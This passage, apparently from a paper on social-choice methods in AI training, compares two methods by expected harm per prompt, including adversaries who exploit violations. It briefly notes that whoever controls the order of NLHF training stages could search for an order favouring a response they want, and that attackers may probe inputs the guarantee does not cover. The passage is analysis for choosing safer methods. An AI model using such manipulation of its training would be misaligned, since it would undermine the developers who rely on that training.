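The third row allows for training that falls short of the guarantee. With the best guesses, B prevents 0.01 × 0.9 × 8 = 0.072 points of harm per prompt and gives up 0.05, so B is better. The last column changes one estimate at a time. Only the violation rate has a plausible range that includes its reversal point, so the developer should measure it first. If the true rate is 1%, a random sample of about 4,000 prompts would usually rule out a rate below 0.69%. Smaller errors in several estimates can also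 reverse the choice. A violation rate of 0.8% and a harm of 6 points would reduce B's benefit to 0.043, less than the 0.05 it gives up.

Now suppose the developer finds that only 0.1% of ordinary prompts produce a violation. B's benefit falls to about 0.007 points per prompt, which makes A look much better if nobody is looking for violations. But suppose 1% of prompts come from people who are looking for them, half of their attempts succeed against A, and each success does 20 points of harm. If B stops 90% of those successes, it prevents another 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 20 = 0.09 points of harm per prompt, which makes B the better choice again.

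Whether someone can exploit a violation depends on what they know and control. Holliday and Pacuit note that a voter whose honest ballot would hurt their favourite doesn't always gain by staying home. Under some rules, a different ballot with the same first choice would keep the favourite winning. An annotator would also need to know roughly how others had answered. Someone who controls the order of NLHF's training stages has a better opportunity, because they could search for an order that favours the response they want, even if random orders seldom matter.

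Attackers may also look for inputs that the guarantee doesn't cover. If B stopped only a third of the successful attacks, it would prevent about 0.04 points of harm per prompt in total, less than the 0.05 points lost by using it, and A would be the better choice. The developer therefore needs to test the same attacks on both methods before choosing B for its protection.
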